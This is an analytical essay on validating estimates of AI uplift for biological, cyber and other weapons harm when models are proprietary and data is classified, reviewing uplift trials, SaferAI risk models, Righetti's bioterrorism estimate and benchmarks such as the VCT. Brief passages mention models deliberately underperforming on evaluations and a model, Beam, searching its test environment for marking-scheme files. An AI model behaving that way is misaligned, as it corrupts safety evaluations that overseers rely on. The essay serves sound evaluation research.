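# Checking estimates of AI-enabled harm when the models are proprietary and the data is classified

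## What an uplift estimate claims and what secrecy hides

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them for dangerous abilities before release. Some of these tests examine whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company uses the results to estimate the model's *uplift*, which is how much it increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task. A high estimate can lead the company to add safeguards or hold the model back, and governments use the same estimates when they write rules. Outsiders have trouble checking these estimates because the company owns the model and often the tests, and governments often classify what they know about would-be attackers.

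A short passage by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to an official account of this evidence gap. The report reviews the science, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The direct way to measure uplift is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI model and without it, for instance with internet access only. Such studies are hard to do lawfully for weapons, because running or publishing one risks violating national security laws or the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. The findings may also be harmful to share. Researchers therefore often measure how much AI helps with similar but harmless work, such as making a pharmaceutical. Governments also tend to classify the relevant data, especially on how states use AI. Bengio and colleagues consider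 it unclear whether existing evaluations over- or underestimate the danger.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January, already noted that key evidence is often classified. An October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), added that many studies of biological risk lack peer review or independent replication.

### What the claim has to specify

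An uplift figure means little unless we know for whom, at what task, and compared with what. Definitions of the word also differ, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has used "uplift" for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body since renamed the AI Security Institute, tied it to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant a change from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

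Uplift is measured against a *baseline*, which is what the same person could do without the model, usually with internet access only. The baseline moves because search engines and free models improve every year. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift trials, one of whom likened the moving baseline to the frog in slowly heating water. Each new model may add little to existing tools while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. A developer could therefore truthfully report small uplift for every model in a long series.

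An uplift estimate also depends on the *proxy task*, the harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one because it needs similar skills, and on which version of the model developers test. They often test a *helpful-only* model, a version not trained to refuse requests, to learn what the system can do. The public gets a version that refuses many harmful requests. A figure for the helpful-only model describes the risk if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model, and it can differ widely from a figure for the public version.

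*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, is an example of a fully specified claim. For the biological part of the trial, the researchers recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. The scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, the control group had a search engine, and specialists graded the written plans without knowing which group had produced them. The researchers also separated help with writing a plan from scratch from help with improving an existing one. Model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the trial confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. A model can therefore teach as well as someone with a doctorate without showing a material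 gain over a search engine.

Developers compare such results with a *threshold*, a level of capability or risk at which they have said they will add safeguards or withhold a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets such thresholds. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because, according to Bengio and colleagues, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. That is a weaker claim than a measurement, and an outsider would need to know how thoroughly the testers looked in order to judge it.

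*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot, rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies and recommends a rich description of how AI changes what people do. This seems right for designing safeguards. But a company with a threshold has to decide whether a model crosses it, and a description doesn't settle how much change counts as crossing.

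### Why "twice as likely" is half a result

Suppose a person with internet access has a 5% chance of completing some harmful task, and a 10% chance with the model. For a harder task, the chances are 0.1% and 0.2%. The model doubles the chance of success in both cases, but over 1,000 attempts it adds 50 successes on the first task and one on the second.

A calculation of expected harm multiplies the difference in success rates by the number of attempts and the harm from each success. The single extra success may still matter more than the fifty if the harder task is far deadlier. Nobody can recover the difference from the ratio alone. If a developer reports a doubling but withholds the baseline, and outsiders think the baseline is between 0.1% and 5%, the report is compatible with anything from one to 50 extra successes per 1,000 attempts. Reporting the difference without the baseline also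 misleads, because a gain of five percentage points doubles a 5% success rate but raises a 50% rate by only a tenth. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore calls for effects in their original units, with confidence intervals, next to any standardised measure.

Rare successes are also impractical to measure directly, because a trial would need too many participants. With the usual conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs roughly 430 people in each group to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% one, and about 23,500 in each to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and the largest had just under 5,000. Trials therefore use tasks that a fair share of people can complete, and someone has to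 extrapolate from those tasks to the rare event.

### From a test score to expected harm

The reasoning usually has three steps. Someone uses a model's test score to infer how a person would perform with its help, then uses that performance to infer how likely a real attacker is to complete an attack, and that likelihood to infer how much harm to expect. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of the inference people draw from a score. Each step therefore needs its own stated conditions and evidence, and the doubt at each step carries over to the conclusion. An analyst who is 80% confident in each of three independent steps should be about 51% confident in all three. In practice, people often don't examine these steps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes scores that rest on chains of proxies whose validity the benchmark makers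 assumed without justifying it.

Bengio and colleagues cite a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That score does not establish whether a novice using o3 works better at the bench. To check, experimenters need to give people the model and watch them work, ideally using several models with different scores to see whether the higher-scoring ones help people more. A cheaper check is to examine how the score was obtained. The model may have seen the questions in training or found a shortcut through a multiple-choice format, or the testers may have failed to draw out what it can do. Models with similar scores can also behave differently. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, while their benchmark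 scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

The step from performance to a completed attack is harder to check, because nobody can let an attack happen to test it. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early literature in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and knew of no empirical study that connected access to information through language models with the later stages of an attack, such as laboratory work and release. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Models have changed a great deal since, but a better model does not answer the objection to inferring a completed attack from access to information. As partial checks, experimenters can run people through several stages in sequence, specialists can record beforehand how closely a proxy task matches the real one, and historians can establish where actual plots failed.

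One of the specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on the routes nobody studied. Some of the untested routes are ordinary. According to Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most evaluations cover guidance on producing a pathogen in a laboratory, and researchers understand the operational side less well. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, graders gave each plan a probability, from 0 to 100%, of leading to the delivery of a weapon. That figure is a specialist's opinion of a written plan, though it could be mistaken for a rate of successful attacks.

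Expected harm also depends on how many people try, how often, and what each success does. Transformer reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. One reading is that lack of skill was never the main constraint, so adding skill changes little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that few people have had both the skill and the wish to kill, and fears that AI could supply the skill to those who already have the wish. The low number of attacks is consistent with both readings. Checking an estimate of expected harm would require evidence on attempts as well as successes, including abandoned and foiled attempts, and a comparison of the harm that a model of an attack predicts with the harm that past events caused.

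### Checking the test and checking the estimate

All of these checks are forms of *validation*, which means they bear on whether an estimate corresponds to the real quantity it is meant to describe. *Verification* is narrower and confirms only that someone carried out a test and reported it as stated. For example, an auditor might read the logs and confirm that a developer put 200 stated questions to a stated model version and added up the marks correctly. That verifies the score, but if the questions were textbook trivia, the score is still poor evidence of uplift. Validating the estimate would require comparing it with what people achieve when they have the model. The distinction matters under secrecy because an auditor can often verify a result confidentially, and a reader may then take "independently verified" to mean "correct".

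Validation includes checking *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, if a model makes written attack plans longer and more fluent but no more workable, graders might give them higher marks even though the ability being tested has not improved. Validation also includes checking *external validity*, the degree to which a result holds for other people, models and settings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, observes that researchers cannot recruit terrorists. They therefore have to assume which traits matter and find volunteers who share them. If the volunteers are employees of an AI company, they may have more technical skill than many attackers, and a sound result about them may not apply to those attackers.

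### What is out of sight, and for what reason

Different gaps in the record block different checks.

| What may be hidden | Who usually holds it | What others cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompts and tools | The developer | Whether the tested model matches the released one, and whether testers drew out its full ability |
| Tasks and scoring rules | Whoever built the test: a developer, a contractor or a government | Construct validity |
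| Intelligence on attackers | Governments | Whether the volunteers and scenarios resemble real attackers |
| Full results | The developer and its testing partners | The size of the effect, its uncertainty, and any tests left out of the summary |

Developers and researchers, like the public, can lack information. Governments may keep intelligence from the developers whose models they worry about. Test makers may reasonably withhold their questions from developers, who could otherwise train a model on them. Researchers can lose access to the version of a model they are studying. A specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was preparing a cybersecurity trial when the publicly available model began to refuse more requests, though its name had not changed, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

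Different kinds of secrecy have different remedies. Trade secrecy protects a company's commercial position, and the company can waive it or admit an outsider under contract. Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property, competition and security as legitimate reasons for withholding information about training data, but add that silence can also conceal problematic practices. Classification is a government's decision that a company cannot waive, though people with clearance can work with the classified material, as some government testers do. Treaties and laws can prevent an experiment from being run at all, which leaves no result for a contract or clearance to reveal.

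User privacy protects people who have no part in the dispute. Records of real conversations would show how often users seek dangerous help and how far they get, but they also contain users' medical, legal and family affairs. Publishing counts and anonymised summaries instead loses some detail but preserves most of the privacy. The last reason for secrecy is that some information is too dangerous to publish, whoever owns it (an "information hazard"). The useful question is then how much detail to give each audience. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed favoured tiered access, in which a few readers see the sensitive material and everyone else gets enough to interpret the result.

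From outside, these reasons are hard to tell apart. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely ever to appear, for "proprietary or security" reasons, and readers cannot know which reason applied. Their example of a published result with key methods missing for safety reasons is Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release). Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's testing from the same period as evidence that a model without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks, where earlier trials had found little or none. Some details missing from such documents would not help anyone build a weapon, but readers need them to interpret the uplift. One interviewee complained that model cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the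 task, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam.

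## Expert estimates and risk models

Analysts have to combine results from tests and trials with specialists' beliefs to estimate the chance of a rare attack. A *risk model* does this by splitting an attack into parts, assigning a number to each part and multiplying the numbers. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting such numbers from specialists. Analysts in the nuclear power industry have used both for decades. Both are particularly attractive when information is secret, because an outsider can run the calculation without access to the AI model and can change any number that looks wrong.

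*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI (December 2025), sets out a detailed public procedure for modelling AI risk. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### SaferAI's six steps

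The analysts first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of each give about 560 combinations. The analysts kept nine, favouring those with precedents and dropping implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence network.

They then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They further split the chance of success into stages that must all go right. The third step is to estimate every number for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, incident reports and case studies. A specialist reviews this baseline.

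The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurable facts about an AI model that bear on how much it would help. The team uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that an AI model attempts without a human user. Uplift trials would also qualify, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new model. Reports of real incidents are still scarce.

In the fifth step, experts connect benchmark scores to the baseline. They take one task, suppose it is the hardest that an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to get through a given stage of the attack. With estimates for about five tasks of rising difficulty, analysts can draw a curve from score to probability and use it to find the probability for any AI model, including one that nobody has built yet.

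Because each answer is a range, the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible annual losses. Each repetition uses only one expert's values, so a pessimist's guess about one stage is never combined with an optimist's guess about the next.

### How modest errors multiply

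The equation underneath all this is short:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

In a hypothetical case, 200 criminal groups each attempt an attack five times a year, and each attempt must pass four stages, with a 50% chance of passing each one. Experts then judge that a new AI model would raise the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of passing each stage, and the damage per successful attack by a fifth each.

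| | Without AI | Every number a fifth higher |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of passing each stage | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of passing all four stages | 6.25% | 13% |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $480,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $25 million | $90 million |

Counting each stage separately, the calculation multiplies seven numbers. If each is 20% too high, the result is about 3.6 times what it should be (1.2 to the seventh power). Few reviewers would object to an error of that size in a single number, such as an estimate of 60% where the truth was 50%. If the AI model adds nothing, the experts have reported $65 million of annual uplift that doesn't exist.

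If each number is a fifth too high or too low at random, much of the error cancels, and the total is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. But errors with a common cause can all point the same way, and the uplift estimates all depend on the AI model's benchmark score. Murray and colleagues point out that if testers fail to draw out what the model can do, or the model underperforms on purpose, every estimate will be too low. They expect this to be the largest source of uncertainty in the calculation.

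Some of their simplifications also bias the total in a known direction. They give no weight to routes they haven't modelled, and their ranges cover uncertainty about the average attack but not about rare disasters. Both choices make the total too low. They also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI model and makes full use of it, which makes the total too high wherever safeguards work. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

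### How the experts answer

SaferAI collects judgements with a procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the scenario alone. For every number, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the range contains the truth. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and letting them set their own confidence level is supposed to reduce this. The group then meets to discuss where its members disagree most. Afterwards, each expert answers again alone, with no obligation to agree, and the analysts combine these second answers.

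For the companion paper, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each gave 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, with ranges and written reasons, and then completed a second round. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they agreed least about the most capable AI models, where the estimates matter most.

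Some answers were odd. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that an expert was accurate, since all nine could be wrong.

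### Three planted errors

While specialists were reviewing the baselines, Murray and colleagues tested one of the specialists. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the supporting reasons to match, and sent it to him with a warning that it might contain false values. He objected to all three. They had raised the most likely value for one stage of the attack from 50% to 85%, which he thought was probably a little high, and he suggested 60%. They had raised the value for another stage from 70% to 90%, and he said only that this felt a little high too. He objected most clearly to the largest change, a cut from 90% to 25% in the chance that attackers could gather the files they wanted.

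The team concludes that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. The test can't support that conclusion, because the appendix prints his comments on the three falsified estimates but not on the other nine. If he criticised only those three, he did very well, since someone picking three of the twelve at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of finding them. But if he also called six of the genuine estimates a little high, someone picking nine at random would have caught all three false ones 38% of the time.

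Three catches are also too few to establish a detection rate. A reviewer who spots only 37% of such errors will still catch three in a row about one time in twenty. Reviewers also don't normally know to look for planted errors, as this one did.

The experiment shows that one specialist read closely enough to notice false numbers, and that his beliefs were closer to the original numbers than to the false ones. It can't show that the originals were right, and the team itself had marked the sources for all three as weak. It also didn't test the estimates of AI uplift, for which there are no crime statistics. Still, the idea deserves a larger trial, with several reviewers who aren't warned about the false numbers and a full record of false alarms. It would be most useful where reviewers see confidential evidence and everyone else has to trust that they read it carefully.

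### Language models in place of experts

One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, and human experts estimated AI uplift for only one of the nine. Covering the whole set required thousands of estimates, so the team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, each with an invented background and approach.

They checked this substitution in several ways. In earlier tests, the AI estimator identified from task descriptions which tasks had taken human teams longer, gave higher uplift for harder tasks, and adjusted sensibly when the attacker or the defender became stronger. Its answers closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. Estimates based on two different cyber benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. One specialist also checked all the uplift values for implausible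 ones.

Most of these check only consistency, and an estimator can be consistent but wrong. In the ransomware scenario, the AI estimates could be compared directly with those of the nine humans. Murray and colleagues found that the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. If all three quantities in the equation were 70% lower, the total would be under 3% of the human figure. In the full calculation, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was much larger than the AI's, by a factor that could exceed ten.

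The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. One AI model played all five, so their agreement may reflect that model's opinion rather than confidence. They sometimes gave lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although they had been told in the prompt that an AI model able to do the harder task could also do the easier one.

Awkwardly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also estimating how useful an AI model of its own ability would be to criminals, because its score on one of the two benchmarks was used to represent the state of the art in late 2025. The risk models showed uplift at that level in seven of the nine scenarios. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. That seems right, because Claude's estimates may differ tenfold from the humans' on the only scenario both estimated, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

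### From a laboratory trial to an epidemic

Bioterrorism has far fewer past events to learn from than cybercrime. Righetti (2025) tried to work around this lack of data in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. He considers a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five, who sets out to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, and asks how much a given test result for an AI model should raise the estimated chance of this.

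He imagines a scenario in which two trials have been run. In the first, which is randomised, an AI model adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a known virus within three months. In the second, graduates write attack plans with AI help, and specialists rate the plans as satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates, with an arrow wherever he changes a number for this scenario.

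| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

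He also assumes a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths if it does. The yearly probability of a lone-wolf epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and the average number of deaths per year, counting years without an epidemic, rises from 2,000 to 14,000.

Only part of that rise comes from the trials. A reader can check this by multiplying the central values and applying the changes one at a time. Raising the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% takes the yearly probability from about 0.16% to 0.47%, which is roughly a third of the total increase. The rest comes from assuming that the same AI model would double the success of PhDs and raise everyone else's tenfold, and that twice as many people without a PhD would try once they knew that AI could help. The second trial does not change the calculation, because Righetti reasons that people who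 needed AI to get through the laboratory work would be less able on average, and that this roughly cancels the help they get with planning.

The share of people who would try is the weakest input, and the result is proportional to it. Counting past cases gives about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year, while some specialists Righetti consulted gave answers as high as 100. The 20% chance of an epidemic is also hard to check, because Righetti bases it largely on private conversations and offers the sensitive details only to some decision-makers. The three guesses he publishes for it multiply to 16%.

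For several inputs, Righetti drew on a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting. Some questions were conditional, such as how likely a science graduate is to make a virus after a given period of effort. The median answer was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Respondents also expected about 35% of attackers to persist for three months and 5% for a year. Together these answers imply an overall success rate of about 1%, with 85% of the successes coming from people who persist for at least six months. Righetti infers that an AI model would have to speed novices up a great deal within three to six months to change the risk much.

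Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Their answers about laboratory success spanned several orders of magnitude. They split into two camps on whether anyone could already identify a virus able to cause an epidemic, and some seem to have read that question differently from others. Righetti gave the survey little weight on that question. He treated its estimate of how many people would try as an upper bound, because some answers looked unreasonably high, and relied on the survey more for laboratory success. Each choice has a reason, but together they make the result depend mainly on his own judgement.

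When he assumed the AI model could also help find new dangerous viruses, his estimate rose to 1.3% and about 52,000 deaths a year, which he describes as close to what the institute's respondents expected.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians ranged from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had not seen the report's figures first.

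The remaining difference matters for policy because it affects whether an AI model reaches the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework, which Righetti takes to be about $100 billion. He values his 12,000 additional deaths at about that amount. By the same method, the reviewers' 6,000 additional deaths come to about $53 billion, roughly half the threshold. Using averages instead of medians changes the result even more. Righetti calls his headline figures expected deaths, but they are medians of simulated results that have a long upper tail. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), his ranges imply averages about four times as high, which would put the additional deaths at more than $400 billion, far over the threshold.

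### Can a rough number be shown wrong?

Defenders of these calculations reply that a rough number is better than none because events can refute it. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If the yearly statistics don't change, something in the model is wrong. A forecaster who had predicted only "significantly higher" damage could always claim to have been right.

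Comparing forecasts with recorded harm works best for frequent crimes. One of Murray and colleagues' risk models implies that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise once AI models can solve every task in a certain benchmark, enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. If the rise doesn't come, the forecasters could answer that developers had blocked the misuse, whereas the calculation assumed unrestricted access, or that companies had improved their defences. Murray and colleagues concede that AI capabilities and attack figures keep changing at the same time, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. They would rather register predictions before cyber uplift trials and compare them with the results. That is a much better test, because nobody can adjust the predictions afterwards.

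The reply mostly fails for a lone-wolf epidemic. If the true risk is 1% a year, there is still a 37% chance of a century without one, and the chance of seeing none would fall below 5% only after about 300 years. Only the top of Righetti's range, about 13% a year, could be tested to a similar standard within a generation, after about 22 years without an epidemic. He cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, on the general problem that past events are little help in judging forecasts of rare ones.

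The inputs to a risk model are easier to test than its total. A laboratory trial can test whether graduates succeed more often with AI. Governments may be able to check how many people try. Some specialists told Righetti that the true American figure for one toxin was more than 30 times the public count.

Readers can also find mistakes in a published calculation without waiting for any event. Righetti writes that a science graduate has a 50% chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, but his tables have 26% in one place and 33% in another. The summary tables also label that row as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, although the totals are correct only if the numbers are success rates. Using 50% for everyone without a PhD would raise his estimate from 1% a year to nearly 2%. Outsiders can work this out because he published every input. They can't do the same when a developer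 publishes only a verdict of "low risk" or only the final probability, so that developer can't claim to have offered a number that others could refute.

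## Benchmarks, planning exercises and computer-based trials

Risk models such as SaferAI's depend on benchmark scores, which are the cheapest evidence about uplift to collect. Trials with people test more directly whether AI helps someone cause harm, but most end in a written answer or a plan, and someone still has to judge whether it would work. Nearly all the published examples concern biology.

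### What a virology score measures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, is one of the most widely used biological benchmarks. Its 322 questions test whether a model can troubleshoot difficult laboratory work. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

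An average of 22% is well above what guessing would produce, because the marking is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a respondent earns credit only by selecting every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing at random has at best a one in 16 chance of getting a question right. Suppose a question has seven statements and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The expert would get the whole question right only 21% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a model that judges 91% of the statements correctly would make about half as many mistakes as the expert and score 52%, more than twice as high.

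Scores also depend on choices that a headline figure leaves out. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 52% for Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. That score covers only the 107 questions in a revised 279-question VCT that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%, and it isn't directly comparable with o3's. Reflection AI also marked refusals as wrong answers, so the score could understate what Beam can do once users train the refusals away.

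### When a score can rule danger out

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined what eight developers had published. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public benchmarks were "saturated", meaning that models already scored close to the maximum, and the VCT was the main exception. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out many practical complications. In one popular test, for instance, models look for errors that the test makers planted in public protocols, whereas a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

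A made-up example shows the asymmetry. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass a certain test. A model that passes has a 28% chance of being dangerous, up only slightly from 20% before the test, while one that fails has a 3% chance.

That reassurance depends on the testers having drawn out everything the model can do. If poor prompting, missing tools or deliberate underperformance mean only 60% of dangerous models pass, a model that fails is exactly as likely to be dangerous as it was before the test. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes the same point qualitatively, and adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly suspecting a harmless one.

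By 2026, few benchmark scores were low enough to be reassuring. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The lowest score among the 13 was 48.3%, against a reference figure of 31% for human experts, so the test can't be used to rule out any of them as a risk.

High scores were also a poor basis for ranking the models. Beam came first on the pathogen test with 61%, but the top five models were within one percentage point of each other, and the choice of questions alone can easily shift a score on a 100-question test by five points. Beam came eleventh on two tasks where models had to use software tools to solve a biological design problem, so a regulator ranking the models by danger would get a different order from each test. Reflection AI also noticed that Beam sometimes searched its test environment for files that might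 contain the marking scheme. Beam found nothing useful, but a model that did could earn a high score without having the ability being tested.

SecureBio, which writes many benchmarks and so has an interest in defending them, argues that they provide the best evidence for the money. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large uplift trial costs millions. SecureBio proposes linking the two by recording where people in a trial fail despite having AI help, then checking whether benchmark questions on the same points separate better models from worse ones. If they did, developers could run one expensive trial and use benchmarks to estimate how later models would have done.

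### Keeping the questions hidden

Testers can check for memorised answers with a *held-out set*, test items kept from the developer so that a model cannot have been trained on them. If a model does much better on published questions than on equally difficult held-out ones, it has probably memorised some answers.

Leaked benchmark questions affect human participants too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people questions from several benchmarks. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on one of the two early.

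When a benchmark's questions are kept private, outsiders can't judge whether they are any good. SecureBio points out that the more closely a test resembles a specific threat, the stronger the case for keeping it private, so the most relevant tests may get the least scrutiny. Sharing the questions confidentially with an auditor helps. It is also hard to keep the questions from the developer of a proprietary model, since they usually have to pass through the developer's servers. A held-out set then stays held out only if the developer deletes the records or agrees not to use them.

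### Planning an attack on paper

In the early controlled trials, people wrote attack plans. In 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the difference in the plans' viability was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), meaning that a difference at least that large would appear 64% of the time if the model had no effect. But a trial with 15 teams can reliably detect only a very large effect, roughly 1.5 standard deviations, so the result was compatible with a moderate benefit. The models also dated from the summer of 2023.

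OpenAI's larger trial the same year gave 50 experts and 50 students either GPT-4 and the web or the web alone. OpenAI found at most a mild benefit, and no result remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by that number, so with ten comparisons each is tested at 0.5% instead of 5%. This reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety test.

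Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of a planning trial that Anthropic ran for its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it compared, but it evidently left out older trials such as OpenAI's.

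Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Ho and Berg give the internet baseline as 25%, so these ratios correspond to scores of about 63% and 43%. With such small groups, chance variation in the control group's average could change the ratios substantially. If that average had been 32%, the Opus 4 ratio would have been about 2.0, and at 18% it would have been about 3.5.

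Ho and Berg were also puzzled by Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk, which was five times the baseline. Five times the 25% baseline is 125%, so if scores stop at 100%, no model could have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not published the range of scores or the grading rubric, so readers couldn't tell whether this was a mistake.

Anthropic's decision did not depend on crossing that threshold. The company later described the stronger safeguards on Opus 4 as a precaution, which was a reasonable response to a trial of that size.

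### Novices with several models at once

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, used questions with known answers instead of an attack plan. They recruited 57 novices and gave some of them access to several leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, took the written tests, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computing task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

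The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. The two measures differ only modestly here because the baseline is low. With a baseline of 50%, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 81%, or 1.6 times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27% if the baseline was 5%.

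On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. The score with AI was higher than the expert average of 22.2%, but the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30. Comparing novices with and without AI is fairer because both groups had the same time limit, but that comparison relies on only ten people, some of whom may have had experience testing language models.

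These results also show that a developer can't calculate how well novices using AI would do from a model's benchmark score, because the relationship between the two scores differed across three tests. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using AI scored 25%. On the pathogen test, both scored 41%. On a general test of difficult academic questions, the best model alone scored 21% and novices using AI scored 28%.

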